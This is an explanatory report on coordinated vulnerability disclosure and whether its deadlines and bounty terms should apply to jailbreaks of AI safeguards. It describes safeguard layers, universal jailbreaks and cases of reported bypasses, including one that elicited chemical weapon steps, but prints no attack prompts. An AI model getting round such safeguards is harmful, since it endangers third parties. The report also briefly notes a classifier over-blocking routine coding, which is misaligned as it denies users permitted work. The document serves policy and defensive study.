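# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for publishing weaknesses in AI safeguards

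## Software flaws, AI safeguards and the question of when to publish

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way of handling security flaws that outsiders discover in software. Whoever discovers a flaw (the finder) reports it privately to the software's maker (the vendor). The vendor gets some time to repair it, and then one or both publish what was wrong. Finders and vendors moved towards this arrangement around 2000, after years of quarrelling over it.

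AI developers now have a similar problem. They use safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack, and people outside the company keep finding ways past them. A developer can often block such a bypass quickly, but other people can often find it again, and there is no settled custom for when the finder should publish it or in how much detail.

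### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause may be a programming error, a design decision or an unplanned interaction between two systems. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. An exploit that only demonstrates that the flaw exists is called a proof of concept.

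A patch is an update that repairs the product. Even after its release, each copy of the product stays vulnerable until whoever runs that copy, the "deployer" in CERT/CC's terms, installs the patch.

### Never, at once, or after a delay

Some vendors prefer never to publish a flaw, because non-disclosure protects trade secrets and avoids bad press. Some finders also favour it, hoping that attackers will not discover a flaw nobody talks about. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on how well this works are hard to find because the flaws stay hidden. A milder form of non-disclosure survives in bug bounties, programmes that pay finders for reports. Most of them still let the company decide whether a flaw is ever published, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), an overview on the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io.

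Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with working exploit code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Users then know how exposed they are and can protect themselves or buy something else, and other researchers can check the finding. But attackers learn of the flaw on the same day, possibly well before a patch exists.

CVD puts a delay between reporting a flaw and publishing it. In CERT/CC's description, the people who know about the flaw during this embargo keep asking what they should do about it and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The finder may then publish all the details, or withhold the exploit and publish only enough for users to protect themselves.

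The delay came out of the dispute between finders and vendors in the 1990s. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, recalls that researchers at first reported flaws to software companies, which ignored the reports and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced flaws without giving details, the companies dismissed them as theoretical. The mailing list Bugtraq, which opened in 1993, gave finders a place to post full details, and by Schneier's account vendors started fixing flaws only once researchers did so. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, added that an honest finder is often not the first to discover a flaw, so silence protects users less than it seems to. Rauch had a stake in the debate as a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq. Opponents thought publication helped attackers. In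 July 2000 Marcus Ranum, who had founded a security software firm, blamed full disclosure for "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's tools, as Lemos (2000) reported in *CERT to disclose software flaws*. That October CERT/CC (2000) took a middle position. It would normally publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, but it would not distribute exploits. It reasoned that finders who saw no responsible way to publish would go public anyway to pressure the vendor to act.

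Not everyone accepted the compromise. A year later a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, was still calling open publication "information anarchy", as Schneier (2001) noted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Schneier came to regard the delay as a good idea, but he argues that it works only as long as the finder can credibly threaten to publish everything.

### How developers guard a frontier model

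Frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually have several layers of safeguards. OpenAI describes its layers as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Because the refusal is learned, a request in an unfamiliar form may get an answer that the plain version would not. Classifiers are separate AI systems. An input classifier checks what the user sends, an output classifier checks what the model is about to return, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trained its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first version cut the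 success rate of attacks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Tighter classifiers can also flag more harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that a new one on its Claude Fable 5 model did so during routine coding.

In account monitoring, staff and automated systems review past use for signs of abuse and restrict or close the accounts responsible. Access controls determine who can use which model or capability. Developers can combine the two. For example, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can refuse a broader range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

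Anthropic uses "jailbreak" to mean an unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak gets a forbidden answer on one question or topic and may fail as soon as the user asks about the next step. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic tested its classifiers against universal jailbreaks in particular because building a weapon raises a long series of questions, and someone with a universal jailbreak does not need a new trick for each of them.

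A software flaw mostly endangers the people who use the software, whereas a jailbreak is carried out by the user and may harm someone who has never heard of the model. Schneier argues that vendors neglect software flaws because the damage falls more on their customers than on themselves. If he is right, vendors could have an even stronger incentive to neglect jailbreaks, because victims who aren't customers can't take their business elsewhere.

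What a developer can do about a jailbreak depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can change the classifiers for everybody at once, so there is almost no delay between releasing a patch and installing it. CERT/CC observes that public disclosure is less common for flaws in services of this kind. A drawback, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, is that users cannot see which version they are talking to, and nobody outside the developer can reproduce the problem once the developer has changed something.

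Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, run a copy without the classifiers and retrain it to refuse less, and the developer has no account to monitor. A later version may have stronger safeguards, but it doesn't change the copies people already have. The closest equivalent in software is probably a cheap embedded device that, according to CERT/CC, might need to be physically replaced before it is safe, though the vendor can at least send out a new one.

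### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

A jailbreak can count as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition, because a developer's rules about what its model must not help with are a security policy in the broad sense, and a jailbreak lets a user violate them. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used the same definition in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* when they asked how existing procedures might extend to machine learning. CERT/CC has since applied the definition to jailbreaks. In January 2025 it issued *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability*, a public note on what it called a "jailbreak vulnerability", and in April it issued *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*.

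Weaknesses in AI safeguards fit less well into Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier and that many organisations use to decide what to patch. The definition of a vulnerability that Cattell and colleagues quoted in 2024 required harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A jailbreak usually leaks nobody's data, alters no records and leaves the chatbot running.

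That definition has since widened. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 2026, include CERT/CC's wording alongside the older test and forbid rejecting a flaw solely because the technology is AI. But they also advise against counting the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. This rule does not mention AI, but a classifier that stops about 95% of attacks seems to fit the description, so many jailbreaks would probably not count as vulnerabilities. The vendor's view also matters, because others in the programme should normally agree when a vendor declares a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025), which assigns identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy.

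In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that AI models should not receive CVE identifiers. It reasons that an identifier is useful when it points to a discrete weakness that someone can fix, whereas every model is open to hostile prompts to some degree. NVIDIA instead places the failure in the application around the model, which did not detect or limit the hostile queries. This argument is more convincing for model files alone than for a hosted service, where the classifiers are part of the product and the developer can repair them.

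Cattell and colleagues would avoid this argument by using a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This includes jailbreaks as well as problems such as biased answers, and they want a separate disclosure process for flaws. Most participants in a 2022 workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with Stanford preferred to start with ordinary security processes and recommended experiments in extending them to AI.

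### One report in two settings

Suppose a researcher finds a memory flaw in a web browser and a universal jailbreak of a hosted model in the same month.

A researcher finds a browser flaw that lets a specially built web page write data outside its allotted memory, which might allow an attacker to run code on a visitor's computer. She sends the vendor a description and a small page that triggers a crash. The vendor's team opens the page, sees the crash and confirms the report. They score the flaw's severity on a standard scale, agree on a publication date with her and fix the code, and she tests the patch before its release. If other products contain the same code, their makers hear about it privately. On the agreed day the vendor ships the patch, both sides publish advisories, and the flaw goes into the CVE catalogue. These steps follow a model process from CERT/CC, which admits that the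 process is idealised, but everyone involved at least knows what is supposed to happen.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may not know where to report it, since some companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Confirming a jailbreak also takes more than opening a page and watching for a crash, which can be enough for a browser flaw. The model's answers vary between attempts, and Cattell and colleagues note that such models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so the developer's staff have to run the researcher's method on many requests and count how often it works. Someone must then judge how much harm the answers could do. That may take a chemist or a biologist, and it is not obvious that this person should work for the developer.

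A researcher who reports a software flaw usually waits before publishing it so that the vendor can write and test a patch. The default wait is 45 days at CERT/CC and 90 at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. An AI developer may need much less time because it can adjust a classifier centrally. Keeping a jailbreak secret may also offer less protection if other people can find it with an account and some patience.

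It is harder to tell when a developer has finished repairing an AI safeguard than when it has finished repairing software. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code, from a mitigation, such as filtering the input, which leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to use. Retraining a classifier on the prompts a researcher reported is a mitigation. A reworded prompt may still get through, and a stricter setting may block harmless requests. The researcher cannot inspect the change, so she can only check whether her original jailbreak still works.

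Her method may also work on other companies' models, as the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note did. The browser vendor can find others affected by tracing who uses the faulty code, but she can't identify other vulnerable models that way. In an extreme case, CERT/CC published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard training method, and found no obvious vendor to coordinate with. Each additional developer she tells might be able to protect its users' potential victims, but might also leak the method. The maker of an open-weight model could not fix the copies already in circulation.

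Finally, she has to decide what to publish. A browser advisory tells users to install the update, and can usually do so without including the exploit code. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The jailbreak is itself text, so a description precise enough for other researchers to test may be most of what an attacker needs. If she publishes nothing, outsiders have only the developer's word that the safeguard now holds, which is roughly the position software users were in before Bugtraq.

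## How fixed disclosure deadlines work in software

A researcher who reports a software flaw often tells the vendor in her first message that she will publish the details on a certain date, whether or not a patch exists by then. CERT/CC has used such a deadline since 2000, and Google's Project Zero has used one for about twelve years. In November 2026 Google and Anthropic both announced much shorter deadlines, mainly because AI has made it more likely that somebody else will discover a flaw while the vendor is still working on it.

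### From the report to publication

Under Project Zero's documented procedure, for example, a researcher sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw and notice of the deadline, normally through the vendor's official security contact. The days count from this notification, even if the vendor doesn't read the report until later.

The vendor should then acknowledge the report, reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it is. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers a model policy for organisations new to disclosure in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, with a reply within five working days and a first assessment within ten. The centre also advises against making finders sign non-disclosure agreements and says organisations need not commit to a repair date.

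Next the vendor writes and tests a patch. Project Zero's researchers often propose a patch and check the vendor's version. They have found patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, according to the team's updated FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). If a vendor replies that the flaw is not a security problem or that it will not fix it, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, because it then considers the flaw an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. Under this rule, if an AI developer rejected a jailbreak report as out of scope, the finder could publish the jailbreak immediately.

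From February 2015 until November 2026, Project Zero could give a vendor up to 14 days past the deadline, but only if the vendor had committed to shipping the patch within that time. The team had seen cases such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline, and it thought a short, clearly defined extension was a fair compromise.

Project Zero opens the report to everyone on the publication date. Until then, only Project Zero members can read it. Since 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report's existence within about a week of filing it, without giving the details. It publishes the report sooner if somebody else has already made the details public or if the vendor asks it to. When it has evidence that attackers are using the flaw against real users, the deadline is seven days.

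### The standards and CERT/CC's 45 days

The finder or a coordinator almost always sets the deadline. Vendors have an international standard to follow, ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which covers how they receive reports and publish advice to users. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111 (2019), covers the steps in between, when the vendor investigates a report and develops a repair.

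ISO/IEC 29147 sets no universal deadline. In the identical US edition (INCITS, 2019), the only thing a vendor's disclosure policy must include is a preferred way to make contact, and a disclosure timeline is optional. According to the introduction, no single fixed process can apply to every case, partly because so many flaws are reported and accurate, complete information is lacking. ISO/IEC marked the standard for revision in September 2025, and a new edition is in preparation.

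CERT/CC has a 45-day disclosure deadline. Hernan (2000) announced it on Bugtraq in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, effective 9 October of that year, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains it in almost the same words.

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline has always allowed exceptions. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting a flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing an established standard or the core of an operating system. It tells vendors its plans beforehand and sometimes negotiates another date, but it makes the final decision. It also declines to publish some reports.

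CERT/CC considers its 45-day deadline already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also thinks that announcing a flaw needlessly early could put the public at risk when nobody seems to be exploiting it.

### Google's change from "90+30" to "Full X"

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, on the theory that publishing before a fix always exposes users needlessly. Project Zero calls this arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a narrower use of the term than CERT/CC's. Vendors took over six months to fix many vulnerabilities and never fixed some, so Project Zero adopted a deadline of 90 days.

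From 2021, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. If the vendor released the patch during the 14-day grace period, Project Zero published the details by day 120. If the vendor had neither released a patch by day 90 nor firmly promised one within the grace period, Project Zero published the details that day.

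On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*. Under the rule, called "Full X", the team publishes X days after the report, whatever the vendor has done by then. X is currently 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The rule removes the grace period and the 30-day delay after a patch.

With a fixed 90-day deadline, users get more time to install a patch if the vendor finishes it early. This was not true under the old rule, under which details came out 30 days after the patch. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a vendor that ships a patch on day 47. The details now come out on day 90 instead of day 77. If a vendor ships on day 89, its users now have one day to install the patch instead of 30. With a 30-day deadline, even a vendor that needs only three weeks to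 ship a patch leaves its users nine days to install it.

The reasons for the change all have to do with language models. Attackers who use them find flaws faster and are more likely to find the same ones as Project Zero, so Silvanovich considers a flaw reported now a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported a year ago. Attackers can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, and Silvanovich now treats the time this takes as roughly zero. If so, 30 days of silence after a patch mainly give users the false impression that the flaw is still secret. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't keep negotiating with vendors over each one. A fixed date needs no negotiation, and software can apply it automatically.

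Google first consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws, and it phased in the shorter deadlines because of their feedback. They worried most that an immediate change would expose unpatched flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also said that a vendor under pressure might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that a vendor with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich largely accepts the first concern, since secrecy still has some short-term value even if that value is falling. Project Zero had already noticed some vendors giving its reports priority over those without a deadline. It suggests that more finders set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by impact again.

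Project Zero will also publish without first deciding whether the flaw is fixed. The team often exchanged several messages with a vendor about this, and it is especially hard to settle for code that outsiders cannot see. The team will still track fixes and tell vendors when they fail, but the publication date no longer depends on whether a fix works. This part of the rule looks useful for hosted AI models, because a finder who can't inspect a developer's classifier can still tell when 30 days have passed.

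### Anthropic and OpenAI as finders

AI developers also set disclosure deadlines, because their models discover flaws in other people's software. Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. Flaws it reports before that date keep the 90-day deadline.

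Anthropic's reasons resemble Google's. The old norms were based on the assumptions that vendors fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic thinks neither assumption still holds, because models help write patches and a flaw that one model can find can increasingly be found by others. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though the announcement contains no figures.

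Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a vendor that is making progress to ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. If a vendor has not answered after 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator. It also limits how many reports it sends to a single project at once, and includes a candidate patch where it can.

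Anthropic disagrees with Google on two points. Google gives every flaw the same deadline because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, while Anthropic gives less serious flaws longer. The second disagreement, which seems more important, is about what happens once a patch is out. Anthropic still generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the patch. If Silvanovich is right that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, most of this wait protects nobody. The wait makes more sense if many attackers are slower or less skilled.

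Anthropic also admitted to a backlog of high- and critical-severity flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline but that it had not yet published. It gave the maintainers of those projects another 30 days. The extension may have helped volunteers with little time, but it probably made Anthropic's deadlines look less firm.

OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same trend. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it said it expected its models to find more flaws and more complicated ones, and it left its disclosure timelines open-ended because vendors might need more time to repair them properly. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. It may publish without consent in several situations, including when attackers are exploiting the flaw, when the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted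 diligently, or when the public interest requires it. Vendors therefore can't tell from the policy how long they have to fix a flaw before OpenAI publishes it.

Neither company's policy applies to reports that outsiders send it about its own models.

| | Default deadline | Extension | Full details if there is a patch | Flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Case by case | No separate rule | Usually sooner |
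| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 14 days | 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | Rare exceptions only | At the deadline | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 14 days | 30 days after the patch | 7 days, plus up to 7 |
| OpenAI | None | Not needed | Usually with the vendor's consent | May publish without consent |

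### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

A vendor has many things to do besides fixing a flaw, and while the flaw is secret, each further week of delay does the vendor almost no harm. A deadline sets a day after which customers, journalists and attackers can read about the flaw even if it is unpatched. This gives the vendor a reason to fix it sooner, but only if the vendor believes the finder will keep to the date. If it expects the finder to extend the deadline on request, asking for more time is easier than fixing the flaw.

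Project Zero has made its deadline credible by enforcing it. By 29 July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, not counting those that vendors had declined to fix, and had published 95 of them without an available patch. Project Zero therefore puts the share fixed under deadline at 95.5%. Since 13 February 2015, when grace periods became available, the share has been 96.9%, or all but 60 of 1,927 flaws.

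The grace period accounts for much of the second figure. Vendors patched 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws within 90 days, which is about 85%, and another 238 during the extra 14 days. The remaining 204 flaws in the total date from before February 2015, and 35 of those, or 17%, went public without a patch. So the share that missed the 90-day deadline fell only from about 17% to 15%, and most of the apparent improvement came from the extra two weeks. Perhaps some vendors would have finished sooner if they had not been able to count on an extension, as they can't under "Full X".

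Exceptions have been rare. Project Zero has granted them on five occasions in twelve years, and they covered ten of its reports:

- a flaw in Apple's operating systems, which stayed secret for 145 days;
- Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of widely used processors, which had 216 days;
- a flaw in Windows that attackers were already exploiting, which had 23 days when the normal limit was seven;
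- three more flaws under attack in October 2020, which had 98 to 101 days;
- four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, which had 136 to 174 days.

Project Zero allows exceptions to its deadline when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could help prevent. The longest delay was for a hardware problem that affected several manufacturers and was very hard to repair. Project Zero lists its exceptions publicly, so other vendors can see how unusual they are and have little reason to hope for one.

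These figures lack a control group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, which seriously weakens them as evidence that deadlines work. Project Zero can compare its record with the decade before, and it mentions one vendor whose response time improved by 40% over seven years and another that began releasing security updates twice as often. But vendors may have become faster anyway as they built better systems for testing and delivering updates. Project Zero's reports are also unusually thorough and come from Google, so a vendor might treat them better than a stranger's report with the same deadline. And if vendors fixed the flaws Project Zero reported by putting others aside, users gained less than the percentages suggest.

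*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to examine whether vendors patched a flaw faster once it was public. It estimates that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

Their data are less clear-cut than this suggests. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that re-analysed their data for 2001 to 2003, found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post attributes this to finders tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealing with those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concluded that private reporting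 made patches about 35% slower.

However, the post seems to interpret its result backwards. In the type of model it uses, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner, and its average coefficient for private reporting is positive. The adjusted result, like the raw data, therefore suggests that private reports are associated with faster patches. The model is crude and explains little of the variation, so it does not refute Arora and colleagues, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on their exact number, especially as the flaws are more than twenty years old. Their study also measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work before then, through the threat of publication.

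Deadlines probably speed vendors up, though the size of the effect is much less certain. Vendors have an obvious motive to respond to a deadline, and Google's researchers saw poor results when vendors chose the date.

The fix rates also do not measure the harm from the 95 flaws that Project Zero published without a patch. Project Zero argues that this harm was small because its reports usually describe one part of a longer attack, and an attacker with the skill to build the rest could probably have found another flaw to start from. It adds that patches tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This argument is reasonable for memory flaws in a browser but applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a universal jailbreak published in full may need no further work. Project Zero observes that opportunistic attackers wait for flaws that take little effort to exploit.

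### How long should a deadline be?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of this problem. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, chooses a day T to publish the flaw. The vendor knows T and chooses a day τ to release a patch. The vendor's cost, C(τ), is lower for later patches because working faster costs more. Users' expected losses from attacks, L(τ, T), are higher the later the patch comes, and they accumulate faster once the flaw is public.

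The vendor bears only a share λ of those losses, for instance through lost sales. It therefore tries to make this sum as small as possible:

C(τ) + λ · L(τ, T)

For society as a whole, the sum that should be small is:

C(τ) + L(τ, T)

Since λ is normally less than 1, the vendor tends to release its patch later than is best for society. CERT/CC can't choose τ, but it can make delay more expensive for the vendor by setting an earlier T. The model's main result is that CERT/CC should allow less time than the vendor would take if left alone.

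In a simplified example with invented numbers, users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $8,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of the loss. On day τ, the vendor saves $60,000/τ by delaying the patch one more day. It will keep waiting as long as this saving is greater than its share of the daily loss.

- With no deadline, the vendor's share is $250 a day, so it releases the patch on day 240.
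- Society would prefer day 60, when the saving from another day's delay equals the full $1,000 that users lose.
- Once the flaw is public, the vendor's share rises to $2,000 a day. That is enough to make it release the patch on day 30, but no earlier.

Any deadline between day 30 and day 240 therefore makes the vendor deliver the patch exactly on the deadline, and the best choice is 60 days. A 10-day deadline would be too short, because the patch would still arrive on day 30 and attackers would have the details for 20 days before then. CERT/CC objects to deadlines under 45 days for essentially this reason, and vendors told Google the same thing.

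Both changes that Anthropic describes would shorten the best deadline. If more attackers discover the flaw on their own, and users lose $2,000 a day while it is secret, the best deadline drops from 60 days to 30. If AI instead halves what the vendor saves by waiting, because a quick patch has become cheaper to write, the best deadline also drops to 30 days. Real vendors differ greatly in both their users' losses and their own savings, so the only good argument for giving them all the same deadline is that it is simple to enforce.

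The developer of a hosted model probably bears a smaller share of the harm from a jailbreak, because many of the victims would not be its customers. If the share in the example were a tenth, the developer would not release a fix before day 75 even if the jailbreak were published, unless embarrassment or the law added to the pressure. But a developer that can adjust a classifier centrally saves little by waiting, and its users don't need an extra 30 days to install anything. If such an adjustment does fix the weakness, a sensible deadline might be days rather than months.

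## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

A finder can hold an AI developer to a deadline only after the company has accepted the report. OpenAI and Anthropic handle the most dangerous kinds of jailbreak mainly through private bounties, whose participants agree to keep their findings secret. Anthropic also has an open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

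### Bounties by invitation

Bounties for jailbreaks are a few years old. Anthropic announced one in August 2024, and according to a comment in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), developers' earlier bounties had not focused on jailbreaks. Anthropic gave invited testers access to an unreleased safety system and accepted only methods that worked repeatedly and produced a variety of harmful answers, so getting a model to print credit card details once would not have counted.

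Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another round the following May. The round offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. People with experience of attacking language models could apply, and Anthropic chose whom to invite. It said a closed programme let it give timely feedback. After that round, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only programme for its Claude Opus 4 model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that other people had posted publicly, for instance on social media, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats.

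OpenAI's bounties are narrower. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced this to five questions on biology, which the model had to answer in a new conversation without triggering moderation. The first person to get all five answered would receive $25,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since the end of July it has covered GPT-5.6 and later models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted.

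OpenAI has since raised its payments for other flaws too. The highest reward in its general bug bounty rose to $172,000 in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times what it pays for a universal biological jailbreak.

OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They describe the secrecy required by both programmes as indefinite. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks to developers himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.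 Both know these channels from the reporting side and would benefit from better terms.

A researcher whom OpenAI turns down has few other ways to report a jailbreak to the company. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program and refers people who find them to its private bounties. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, but a researcher can't know in advance whether a jailbreak will qualify.

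### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic started a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026, after a reported US government intervention had briefly taken the model out of service. Security researchers submit the jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may take part without signing an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

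These terms are close to ordinary CVD, although it is less clear what happens if the finder and Anthropic can't agree on a date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the CBRN bounty to outside pressure on Anthropic, which badly needed to show the government a credible process. The timing supports this explanation, but there are other possible reasons. Security researchers are used to publishing their work and might have stayed away from a programme that silenced them. Instructions for a biological weapon may also be more dangerous to circulate than help with hacking, which defenders can use too.

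Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty, but in the May 2026 version of the policy it gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address. A researcher outside the bounties can therefore report a CBRN jailbreak by email, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not quite right when they write that such a researcher has nowhere to take one. Neither policy states what will happen to the email. Anthropic promises in both to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether that promise covers a problem the policies define as out of scope.

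| Channel | Who may use it | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA on all findings |
| Anthropic, CBRN jailbreaks | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 in May 2025 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing on the timing |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Anyone, by email | None offered | No separate terms |

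### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. The programmes covered conventional security problems, such as theft of company data or access to other people's accounts.

Google does not consider a disclosure programme the right solution for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate legal form has the user explain why the content is unlawful in their country and includes a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method that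 produced the answer, which an engineer would need.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the fixes take so long. Even if Google is right, slow fixes would be a reason for a longer embargo, which CERT/CC sometimes allows, or for not paying a bounty on each report. Google would still need a way to learn about jailbreaks.

xAI's bounty rules direct reports of model problems to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case from more than a year ago, but if a report that serious got no answer from a person, less serious ones probably didn't either.

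Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. That gives a company a motive to leave a jailbreak report unanswered, though outsiders couldn't tell whether it was doing so deliberately or just not checking its inbox. The theory also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to produce such records.

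Who the victim is may explain more about what bounties cover. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what Google's AI bounty rewards, including leaks of a user's private information, interference between accounts, phishing, and theft of the model. In all of these the victim is a user or Google, and OpenAI's public safety bounty has much the same emphasis. A jailbreak mostly endangers people who are neither customers nor the company, so these programmes fit the incentive that Schneier's argument about neglected software flaws predicts.

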